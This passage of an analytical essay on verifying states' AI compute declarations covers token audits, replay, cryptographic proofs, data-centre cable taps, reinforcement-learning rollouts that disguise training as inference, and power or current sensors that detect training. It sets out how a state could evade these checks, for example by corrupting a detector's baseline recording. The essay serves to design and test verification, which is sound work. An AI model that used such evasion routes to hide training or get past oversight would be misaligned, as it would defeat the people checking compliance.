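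This result could also help the balance by testing the state's account of how efficiently it was serving. Batch size is one of the main reasons the same chip can serve thirty times as many tokens in one service as in another, and a verifier would otherwise have to take it on trust. If the rounding errors in an answer depend on the batch size, a replay with the wrong batch size will fail. However, for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the results while the chip was reading the prompt. While it was writing the answer, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same result, though less often in long texts. The test is still promising because batch size affects speed most during writing, and it deserves its own experiment.

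Operators could instead run software that gives the same result regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version, from Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that a later one cut the loss to about 34%. Cankaya estimates the loss at about 20%. These modes are not fully reliable, as *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It presents an alternative with a formal proof that its results repeat. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but it was slower than SGLang's and slower than either program in normal use. A state is unlikely to give up a fifth of its serving capacity for an audit if recording the batch size would work nearly as well.

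Exact replay also works for small training runs, which the state would list in the balance as other declared work. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system that keeps sealed records of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reruns selected stretches. The system reproduced bit for bit all 2,100 steps it tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

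Replay requires the verifier's hardware to hold the model's weights, which a cryptographic proof avoids. The operator publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that commits the operator to one set of weights without revealing them, and attaches a proof to each answer that those weights produced it.

Until recently such proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype, and named checks on AI pacing rules as a possible use. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model Anthropic used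 to test FlashProve.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested the prototype on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. The commitment took 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same tokens, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

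Nobody will prove every answer, because to do so the example fleet would need some 70 to 90 times as many chips as it uses for serving. If a state spent 1% of its serving time on proofs, it could prove about one token in 7,200 to 9,400, which is far more than a verifier needs.

The proof's security also depends on the software. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main guarantees, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and both sides of a treaty would want to do so.

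### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

All these tests check an answer that somebody has already chosen, so a verifier also needs a complete list to choose from. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes to create one by placing devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each device computes a hash of all the data that passes, which is a short code that changes completely if the data change at all. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the state keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the state must produce the matching data in a secure facility for replay.

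The design tries to avoid any component that both sides would have to trust. Glass splitters divert part of the light in the cable, so the state can see exactly what goes to the verifier without being able to interfere with it. The device also evens out timing and overwrites unused fields in the data packets, where someone could hide a message. The researchers are aiming for clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators. They have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The scheme assumes that guards or cameras ensure no other cable leaves the building.

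Storage looks manageable for a fleet the size of the example state's. Chat services often send each output token in its own small message, with about 200 bytes of packaging. If 22% of the state's 10¹⁴ monthly tokens were output, as at DeepSeek, the packaging would total about 4.4 petabytes a month.

A traffic record would make a purely invented token count hard to sustain, because tokens served to outside users have to cross the cluster boundary. It is weaker on internal use, because the company's own agents can generate tokens inside the cluster and the devices would record nothing until a result left it. *Fingerprinting* mentions forthcoming work on taps inside the cluster, which might fill this gap.

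*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses similar records to limit what a state can secretly send out of the building. The verifier regularly picks a recorded output at random, and the state must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less other information the output can carry, such as the weights of a secretly trained model. A state could still train on idle chips but would struggle to get the result out. This method doesn't need an accurate token total, which avoids most of the problems with MFU. The proposal includes only a plan for a prototype.

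The best available measurement of how much data ordinary answers can hide comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which used replay with a shared seed to limit how much stolen data could leave a server this way. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method limited stolen data to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, which would slow a thief at least 200-fold. That is a strong result for a company guarding one service, but a whole country generates much more text. The example state's output would be roughly 90 terabytes a month, and 0.5% of that is about 440 gigabytes, more than the weights of many large models. An agreement would need a much tighter limit, and exact replay is the most likely way to achieve it.

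### From one answer to a national total

The tests differ in what they establish and in how far anyone has tried them.

| Method | What a passed check establishes | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token audit (Velasco and colleagues) | The company counted the tokens in its visible answers honestly | Up to about 70 queries, plus access to the model's probabilities | Llama, Gemma and Ministral models |
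| Replay with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | The declared model and settings fit the answer | None for the operator; a fifth to a third of the writing time for the verifier | Models up to 30 billion parameters |
| Exact replay (Cankaya) | The same, plus the chip, the software and often the batch size | One extra number per pass | Several open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek |
| Cryptographic proof (Anthropic) | The committed model produced the answer | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of serving | A 400-billion-parameter model |
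| Traffic record (*Fingerprinting*) | The list of data crossing the boundary is complete | Storage, and devices on every cable | No device yet |

Proofs that individual tokens were served do not show that a national total is right. Suppose a state serves ten trillion tokens, declares a hundred trillion, and can supply a valid proof for each token it served. The declared total is still ten times too high. Checking the total also requires a random sample from all the declared tokens.

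For that, the state has to commit to its complete list of requests, for instance by handing over hashes, before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. The verifier then picks at random, and a record that the state cannot produce counts as a failure. If a share p of the declared tokens is false, the chance that k random checks hit at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting* gives an example in which 3,200 checks detect false reporting of 0.1% with 96% probability. For a given number of checks, the probability depends on the share of tokens that are false, not on the total. The share that would have to be false depends on the training run. The table assumes, as before, an inference MFU of 10%, a training MFU of 40%, and traffic proportional to the number of chips.

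| Accelerators | Hidden run | Declared tokens that must be false | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12.5% | 23 |
| 100,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 12.5% | 23 |
| 100,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.25% | 239 |
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.25% | 239 |
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.125% | 2,396 |

Even the last row takes little compute. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would prove 2,396 requests of 1,024 tokens in about six hours. A model with 100 billion active parameters might take six times as long, which is still under two days on one chip out of a million. Coding sessions with prompts of 140,000 tokens would take much longer, but proving them would still be feasible for a country.

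The verifier has to sample tokens, not requests. If a tenth of the requests contain nine-tenths of the tokens, a sample of requests would mostly check short chats and miss the traffic that accounts for the chip time. Financial auditors solve the same problem with invoices by picking random dollars, which makes large invoices more likely to be checked than small ones. The verifier can number all the declared tokens in order, pick numbers at random and check the requests that contain those tokens. The state should report input and output tokens separately, because they take different amounts of chip time.

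Honest records will sometimes fail too, because logs go missing and a replay can differ for reasons that nobody can trace. If half a percent of honest records failed, 239 checks would turn up at least one failure 70% of the time, so the verifier could not treat a single failure as proof of cheating. The verifier would need to run about 800 checks and raise an alarm at eight or more failures. An honest state would then have about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a state that also declared 1.25% false tokens would escape detection about 3% of the time.

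Sampling and replaying declared tokens could make the token count one of the most accurately known figures in the balance. The balance as a whole would improve less, because model FLOP utilization (MFU) is a much larger source of error. The check would mainly stop a state from inflating its token count to hide a training run. The state could still hide one if its MFU were higher than the verifier thinks, and sampling won't reveal that unless the replays also confirm batch sizes and serving speed.

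When sampling, the verifier also has to check for work that a state reports twice. Each copy would pass a replay, so the verifier should look for duplicate prompts and compare the times in the traffic record with those in the declaration.

### Checking user numbers from outside

A state that refused to keep such records might offer its user count as supporting evidence. Outsiders can check a user count fairly easily, but it is a poor guide to chip time. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so in a country of 1.4 billion it could confirm a claim of 700 million AI users to within about 43 million. But casual users account for very little of a country's traffic, as China's figures showed, so the state could overstate or understate their number by 300 million with little effect on the balance.

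Market researchers estimate app downloads and website visits from panels of users. These estimates can expose a service that claims 50 million users but has 5 million. However, they miss companies that connect their own software directly to a model, and those companies generate most of the tokens.

Revenue tracks token volume more closely, because companies usually pay by the token. At $2 per chip-hour, the 55.6 million chip-hours behind the example state's traffic would cost about $111 million a month. Selling those tokens might bring in about that much, or about $720 million at the ratio of price to cost that DeepSeek calculated for itself. Free users and internal agents would bring in nothing. Checking revenue could therefore reveal a total that was several times too high, but not the 12.5% of false tokens that would hide a 10²⁵ run.

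Network traffic gives a similar rough check. The 4.4 petabytes of output a month averages about 14 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of a single 100-gigabit link, which is common in data centres. An outside network company could measure that volume without reading the content. Converting bytes back to tokens is imprecise, though, because a service that sends each answer in one piece uses perhaps a fiftieth as many bytes as one that sends it token by token.

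The best outside evidence would probably come from the largest customers. Accountants routinely write to a company's customers to confirm what they bought, and a verifier could do the same with a sample of accounts chosen in proportion to the tokens they used. Foreign customers would be especially useful because the declaring state has less influence over them. Platforms such as OpenRouter already keep their own token counts.

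Operators can also report on their users without exposing them. Anthropic has published an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent by about 235,000 people, using a method it describes as privacy-preserving, which suggests that privacy is no reason to refuse to publish a count. Such a count comes from the operator, so it helps a verifier only if someone else can test it.

### What states would agree to disclose

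The tests that work best need the most access. Replay requires users' prompts and answers as well as the model's weights. The ICML proposal lists three ways to keep them secret. The state can rerun the work on its own machines in a building that the verifier guards, the verifier can rerun it on the verifier's machines in a building that the state guards, or the state can supply a cryptographic proof. The first two need guarded buildings but could use ordinary chips and software. The proof doesn't need a guarded building, and FlashProve hides the weights. But the person checking a reply normally has the user's prompt and answer, which the parties to an agreement would presumably also want to hide.

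Military use is harder to check because a state will not hand over a random sample of what its armed forces ask their models, even to a sealed facility, and may not want to reveal how much they ask. The parties could exempt a fixed share of chip-hours and let inspectors confirm only that the exempt chips stay within that share. In the example fleet, a 5% exemption would be 3.6 million chip-hours a month, enough for 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. That is about half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and five times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so even a small exemption limits which training thresholds the agreement can enforce.

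No existing law would supply the data. The binding rules that *Fingerprinting* lists in China, the EU and California cover acceptable uses, transparency and testing, but not the volume of inference. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system, but only when other checks have failed. The US requirement to report large training runs has ended. Chinese officials publish the country's token totals voluntarily.

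The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety, but not yet about anything like checking declared tokens. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on government talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the concerns that make the talks vulnerable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed "limited and strategic sharing" of emerging threats and of ways to test for dangerous abilities. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Token declarations with random checks would be a much bigger step than incident alerts, because they would give a rival a regular view of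 how a country uses its computers rather than a report of one event the country chose to disclose.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues consider what the two countries might accept. They want to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and they divide the ways of checking into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Token audits and customer confirmations seem to belong with oversight, FlashProve with proof, and devices on data cables with infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for research and testing that both sides can trust and for work with public authorities and industry.

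Industry may be more willing than governments to accept verification. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing the automation of AI development. But amodo has an interest in promoting such tools, and signing a request is much easier than opening a data centre to a rival's inspectors. A company could show its sincerity with little effort by committing to one month of its request records and letting an outside auditor check 239 of them.

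## Inference that is itself part of training

Replaying a sample of declared tokens can confirm that a state's chips produced them, but not what the state used them for. Much of training a modern model consists of running a model and collecting its output, which looks the same on the chips as answering a customer. A state could therefore report every token truthfully while declaring most of a training run's chip time as inference.

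### Reinforcement learning, step by step

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. It reads that text but writes nothing, so pre-training adds no tokens to a declaration. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and the use of tools, and here the model has to write a great deal. One round has four steps:

1. The developer picks a batch of problems that a computer can mark, such as maths questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests.
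2. The current model writes several attempts at each problem. These attempts are called rollouts, and writing them takes the same computation as answering a user.
3. A program checks the answers or runs the tests. Sometimes a second model grades the attempts, which is also inference.
4. Other chips read the rollouts and run a backward pass, which adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

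In the simplest version, each rollout changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log p

where R is the rollout's score, b is the average score of the attempts at that problem, p is the probability the model gave to writing that rollout, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights to raise p. An attempt that beats the average becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. The generating chips then load the new weights, and the next round begins. Only the fourth step changes the weights.

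### How the chip time divides

The rules of thumb used for the token balance give a first estimate of how chip time splits between generating rollouts and training on them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For a model with 100 billion active parameters on the example chip, generating a token at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 10% takes 2 milliseconds, and training on it at 40% takes 1.5 milliseconds. If the developer trains once on every rollout, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 57% of the chip time.

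A developer may discard some rollouts because many of them teach the model little, and this raises the share of chip time spent writing them. If it trains on one in four, writing takes 84% of the chip time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum essay, cites experiments in which results began to suffer when developers trained on only a sixteenth of the data. At that fraction, writing would take about 96%.

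Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered computers, has published how it split compute between generating rollouts and training for two open models. For the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 (2025), machines around the world generated rollouts and sent them over the internet to a central cluster that updated the weights. Generation took about 4.5 times as much compute as training, or 82% of the total. For INTELLECT-3, a larger mixture-of-experts model released later that year, roughly three chips generated rollouts for every one that trained, so generation used about 75% of the chips.

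These measurements are higher than the 57% estimate. Either discarding about 70% of rollouts or generating them at an MFU of 3% instead of 10% would explain INTELLECT-2's ratio. Both runs were small compared with those of the leading companies, which rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the ratio at the frontier could be quite different. INTELLECT-2 also shows that generation can take place far from the chips that update the weights, without fast links between them.

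### Training data written by a model

Developers also use existing models to write training text. They ask a model for problems, worked solutions or explanations, discard the poor ones with a program or another model, and train a new model on the rest. Researchers call this distillation when the new model learns to imitate a stronger one.

Suppose a developer wants ten trillion tokens of such text from a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 milliseconds of chip time per token, generating the text takes 5.6 million chip-hours, while training a model of the same size on it once takes 4.2 million. With no users waiting, the developer could use larger batches and reach perhaps 25% MFU, as Nvidia's offline benchmark did, which would cut generation to 2.2 million chip-hours. The ten trillion tokens would be only a tenth of the example state's declared monthly traffic.

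DeepSeek reported using 147,000 H800-hours for its R1 reasoning model. Creating a dataset for fine-tuning took about 5,000 of those hours, or 3%, and reinforcement learning took nearly all the rest.

Synthetic data is harder to trace than rollouts because it can be stored. A state might generate the text in March and train on it in September, after the March balance has closed. Text that a model writes for a paying customer can also become training data for the provider or the customer. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists finding better ways to limit what a developer can gain from distillation as one of the unsolved problems in his group's proposal for slowing AI development.

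### One run in the token balance

A reinforcement-learning run might use 10 million chip-hours on the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators, which has 72 million chip-hours a month. If the state declares every token its chips generated, including rollouts, and the verifier converts tokens to chip-hours correctly, the run's rollouts count as explained and only its weight updates remain unexplained.

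| Division of chip time, writing to updating | Appears as inference | Unexplained | Unexplained share of the fleet's month | Unexplained, if the whole run took 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, training on every rollout (57:43) | 5.7 million | 4.3 million | 6.0% | 5.2 million |
| INTELLECT-3 (about 75:25) | 7.5 million | 2.5 million | 3.5% | 4.0 million |
| INTELLECT-2 (82:18) | 8.2 million | 1.8 million | 2.5% | 3.3 million |
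| Assumed in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (95:5) | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.7% | 1.2 million |

The last column rescales each run to 10²⁵ FLOP, counting both the rollouts and the updates. A pre-training run of that size would leave 6.9 million chip-hours unexplained. Reinforcement learning would leave less than half as many with INTELLECT-2's split between rollouts and updates, and about a sixth as many with the 95:5 split. The 95:5 split is an assumption about what a developer could achieve, and no published run has been shown to reach it.

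A verifier who set the alarm threshold at 6.9 million chip-hours, the right level for pre-training, would miss all four runs even with perfect measurements. The threshold has to depend on the part of the run that updates the weights, so for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP it should be between 1.2 and 5.2 million chip-hours. The balance in the example has a typical error of about 9 million chip-hours. If the verifier could reduce that to 1% of installed chip-hours, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would be 2.4 million chip-hours, which is enough for the first three rows but not the fourth.

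If the state had declared only the tokens it served to outside users, all 10 million chip-hours would be unexplained. Counting internal tokens therefore means that most of a reinforcement-learning run's chip-hours are treated as explained, unless the declaration lists those tokens separately.

The split between training and inference that the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought verifiers could check has the same weakness. A developer that did only reinforcement learning, and divided its computing as INTELLECT-2 did, could truthfully report that 82% of its computing was inference.

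### A breakdown by purpose

A state should therefore report separate totals for the tokens generated for outside users, internal agents, model tests, rollouts and training data. The verifier could then add the chip time spent on rollouts and training data to the chip time declared for weight updates, and compare the sum with the limit on training. The recitals of the EU's AI Act similarly count synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute.

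The separate totals would also allow a consistency check. A state that declared 8 million chip-hours of rollouts and almost no weight updates would have to explain what the rollouts were for. There are too few published ratios to convert one total into the other precisely, but they could reveal a tenfold error in a declaration.

The company log that Dean and Larsen propose comes closest to a template. It has a field for whether a piece of inference, internal or for customers, feeds into training. They count rollouts as internal inference and data generation as work that improves a model's capabilities. In their hypothetical disclosure, 19% of compute serves customers and another 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on. In the example fleet, that 2% would be 1.4 million chip-hours a month, more than the remainder that a 10²⁵ run would leave under the 95:5 division.

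Checking these labels is harder than checking token counts, because a token's purpose depends on how it is used afterwards. Replay helps identify rollouts, because a model in training changes every round and its output won't match any fixed model on an approved list. Several attempts at the same question would also stand out in a random sample of requests. Neither clue identifies training data generated by an approved model, which replays perfectly. Anthropic's cryptographic proofs have the same limit, since they show which model generated an answer but not who trained on it.

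Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching chips off, needs verified reports of how compute is allocated. He divides verification into checking that the compute visible to auditors matches its claimed uses and checking that there are no hidden uses elsewhere. A token balance helps with both, but it can't detect a false label on a real token.

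### Should verifiers start with inference?

Some researchers would avoid the problem of labels by prohibiting all training on monitored chips. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as checking that monitored computing runs only inference from permitted models. It would combine sampled recomputation or cryptographic proofs with measures to account for undeclared work, and it could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would instead check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP. Lui says it is arguably harder technically, but it would let some training continue.

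Lui reports that the verification plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, puts inference-only checks first and verified training later. David (in Somerville) (2026) explains the practical appeal of this order in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. Verification tools aren't ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With the tools, the data centres could turn back on, and he thinks that bringing the tools closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and more likely.

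Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends that pilot projects start by fitting devices to an existing inference-only system, partly to build confidence among policymakers and industry. amodo, which develops verification hardware, gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that such hardware could prove.

Lui objects to making inference-only verification the main bet. She does not call it useless, and she does not want researchers to go straight to training verification. Her distinction suggests a political risk in preparing only one of the two. If the only tools available are for inference, they can support only a pause, and a government that would accept a cap on training but not a pause would have no way to check the other side's compliance.

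Reinforcement learning also raises a technical objection. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that the usual inference-only measures restrict the communication between servers that pre-training depends on. Cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, while the essay estimates from Google's token totals that text inference needs only about 20 kilobytes a second of input for each rack of 100 H100-equivalents. But generating rollouts is inference, so it needs little bandwidth too. A state with 5% of its computing in secret data centres might update weights there and generate rollouts on the monitored 95%. The essay concludes that current prototypes of inference-only measures would hardly slow training in that case.

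The 5% is a judgement about how well outsiders can count chips. The essay reports that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military assets had a median error of 15%. It argues that chips should be easier to count than missiles, but that probably no one could be sure of finding the last 5%.

### Controlling what leaves the serving machines

One response is to make sure nothing useful for training leaves the monitored chips, since a rollout is no use to a training run until it reaches the chips that update the weights. Traffic records and recomputation together serve this purpose.

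The essay estimates how strict such controls would need to be. In its view, any one of three measures would probably make training with current algorithms impractical:

- Recomputation precise enough that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could carry anything else. Its estimate for existing prototypes was about 1%.
- Wiping the serving machines' memory every few minutes and reloading only approved models, so that a model in training could not stay on them.
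- Proof that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the machines' computing or memory.

The last of these is close to a token balance. The verifier reruns a sample of requests, measures the GPU-hours they take, extrapolates to the whole declared workload and compares the result with the machines' capacity. Because it measures GPU-hours directly, it doesn't have to guess the MFU. The 95% requirement is still hard to meet, because serving occupies perhaps 30% to 80% of an ordinary fleet. An honest operator would have to prove that nearly all the rest was idle, or fill the spare memory with random data that a verifier could check.

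The essay's conclusions rest on about a week of work. According to a more optimistic note added later, checks on memory and recomputation are probably workable at short notice. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that evade the controls, unless AI was already speeding up research. That exception is important because AI agents now complete a growing share of research tasks at the leading companies, so developers may need less than a year.

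Outgoing controls would stop a secretly updated model from sending out its rollouts, but they would let through anything a permitted model legitimately writes, including training data. A permitted model's answers can also improve AI without anyone training on them. Lifland warns that if a pause delays training runs while software research continues, the improvements will accumulate and could produce sudden progress when training resumes. Inference-only verification would not prevent this, since the research could run on permitted models.

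Tom Davidson, a critic of *AI 2040*, also warns that if the agreement collapsed, the owners of a large stock of chips running under restrictions could quickly redirect them to AI research. Larsen, one of the scenario's creators, accepts that a version that mainly limited the number of chips could address this and would be easier to enforce. Such a version would also make the token balance more sensitive.

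Starting with inference is sensible for a pause, since the rule is simple and any weight update on a monitored chip breaks it. It is a poor substitute for a cap on training, because most of a permitted run would be inference anyway. The parties could hedge by including a breakdown of inference by purpose in their first declarations, even if verifiers could not yet check it well. When training resumed, inspectors could then compare each state's output of rollouts and synthetic tokens with an early record of what it normally produces.

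## Measuring power and activity inside data centres

The state writes its own declaration, but meters and sensors would give the verifier independent figures for the two quantities the balance most needs, how many hours the chips were busy and how fast they worked. Physical measurements are fairly accurate for hours and poor for speed, though some recent experiments suggest that a verifier may not need to know the speed.

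### Counting active chip-hours

Electricity meters can count active chip-hours because a busy chip draws several times as much power as an idle one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, put a fully loaded Nvidia A100 at about 370 watts and measured an idle one at 63 watts when cold and 96 watts just after heavy work. The verifier would set a threshold between idle and busy power and count the time above it.

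Suppose meters in the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators show that the chips were active for 60% of the month, or 43.2 million of the 72 million chip-hours. The declared work of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP then implies an average MFU of at least 12.9%, compared with 7.7% from the declaration alone. If the verifier presumes 15%, the unexplained remainder falls from 35 million chip-hours to 6.2 million, and the training that would fit in it falls from 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 8.9 × 10²⁴.

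The count must be accurate, because misclassifying 1% of the fleet's hours would hide, or falsely add, enough hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips that hold rarely used models are hard to classify, because a meter that reports hourly averages would show them as slightly busy all the time. Readings every second would distinguish their occasional requests from the idle time between them.

### Why energy does not convert into operations

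Energy-based compute accounting goes further and converts electricity use into a number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write a chip's power as

power = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power the chip draws whatever it does. If r were fixed, a meter would count operations. They measured how far r moved on an A100 that was multiplying large tables of numbers.

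| What changed | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5-fold |
| The values of the numbers | 1.88-fold |
| Where on the chip the numbers came from | 1.04-fold |
| Clock speed and voltage | about 1.5-fold (assumed) |

Each operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a 25-fold range. The effect of clock speed is an estimate because the researchers could not control the clock on the machine they used. Faster clocks need a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so varying the voltage by 10% either way changes the energy by a factor of about 1.5 between the lowest and highest voltage. Temperature also matters, mostly through P₀, because a hot chip leaks more current.

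Multiplying large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte, so the small effect of memory there is a poor guide to inference. Kimpson and colleagues expect the memory factor to grow substantially in work limited by memory bandwidth, since reading from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from on-chip memory. Generating answers is limited by memory bandwidth, so the computation done by a fleet that serves users is probably harder to infer from its electricity use than the computation done by their test chip.

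They then calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at its 16-bit peak. They assumed that the verifier already knows that the declared work ran, and in which number format. The hidden share is at most the smaller of

[h × (r_max − r_min) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_hidden  and  2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy one declared operation might take, r_hidden is the lowest energy a hidden operation might take, ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the chip's background power, and F_max is its peak speed. The left-hand limit comes from the verifier's uncertainty about energy use. The right-hand limit comes from the time left on the chip, doubled because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers and run twice as fast.

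With the measured values, the hidden share peaks at 1.16, when h = 0.42. In theory, a meter alone could therefore miss more work than the chip could do in a month of 16-bit arithmetic. In a practical test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the total energy of an honest run, so the true limit lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the verifier reruns the declared work on trusted chips, measures its energy and knows the clock speed, but no method for reading the clock speed from outside is ready to deploy. The 0.51 trillionths of a joule assumed for a hidden operation is the energy used to multiply zeros, which trains nothing. Using the energy of two real transformer layers (the building blocks of language models) instead lowers the ceiling to 0.071, and a tighter range for background power lowers it to 0.059.

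In the example fleet, 5.9% of a month's peak capacity is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.5 times the EU's threshold. This calculation applies results from single A100s to a fleet of other chips, which the researchers do not do, but I see no reason to expect a fleet to do better.

### A detector that knows only permitted work

The pattern of a chip's current over time may be more useful than its total. Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) describes the most direct test so far of whether that pattern matches a declared workload. He recorded a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current. The recordings cover 23.4 hours in which the GPU was idle, training or running inference.

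Most detectors learn from examples of both permitted and forbidden activity. Kimpson fitted his detector only to permitted activity, meaning idleness and inference, and had it flag anything that looked different, so the verifier doesn't need to predict what a cheating state might run. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways.

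He also ran it as a continuous monitor. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of declared work.

The result depends on the recording of permitted work that the verifier uses to fit the detector. When Kimpson left idleness out of the recording, the monitor gave a false alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the failure is less obvious. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording "permitted" work, the detector can learn to accept training and miss it later, while raising no alarm on anything else.

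A fleet would need new recordings whenever it changed its models or software, and each new recording could be corrupted. The verifier could make the recordings on trusted chips, or rerun a sample of the work that the state claims to have done during each recording. Kimpson's experiment doesn't test either remedy.

### The same alarm rate in 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate the example fleet would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or 8.2 million a month. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Its 95% confidence range runs from one alarm in about 1.6 hours to one in about 350, or from 63,000 to 290 alarms an hour across the fleet.

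Nobody could investigate each alarm individually at that rate. Reducing alarms to one a day across the whole fleet would mean one per 2.4 million chip-hours. Demonstrating that lower rate would take about 7.2 million chip-hours without an alarm, or three days of the whole fleet doing work that everyone knows is honest.

The verifier could instead count how many chips are in alarm at once. If each false alarm lasted a minute (an assumption, since the rate doesn't give their duration), about 190 chips would be in alarm at any moment. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over the month needs about 960 chips at any moment, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 9,600, so both would stand out. Splitting each chip's time between training and inference would not help the state much, because about as many chips would be training at any moment.

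This works only if false alarms on different chips are independent. A software update that changed the current pattern on every chip would trigger false alarms on all of them at once, and I expect this to be the main practical problem.

The experiment measured the current of a single chip. Nobody has shown that the method works when a sensor covers several chips, when chips of the same type differ slightly, or when an operator adapts to the detector. An alarm means only that the current did not resemble that of the declared work, and the cause could be a climate model accidentally left out of the declaration. Rollouts in reinforcement learning are inference, so the detector should react only to the weight updates in such a run.

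Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the engineering problems still to solve. MIRI's system overview proposes that people or cameras continuously watch the cabling of any sensors the verifier installs.

### Other signs of training

Several groups have tried to recognise training directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also used a Rogowski coil, clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights, a step that memory bandwidth probably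 limits.

They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, which makes only small updates between long stretches of inference. A rule that looked specifically for the dip raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

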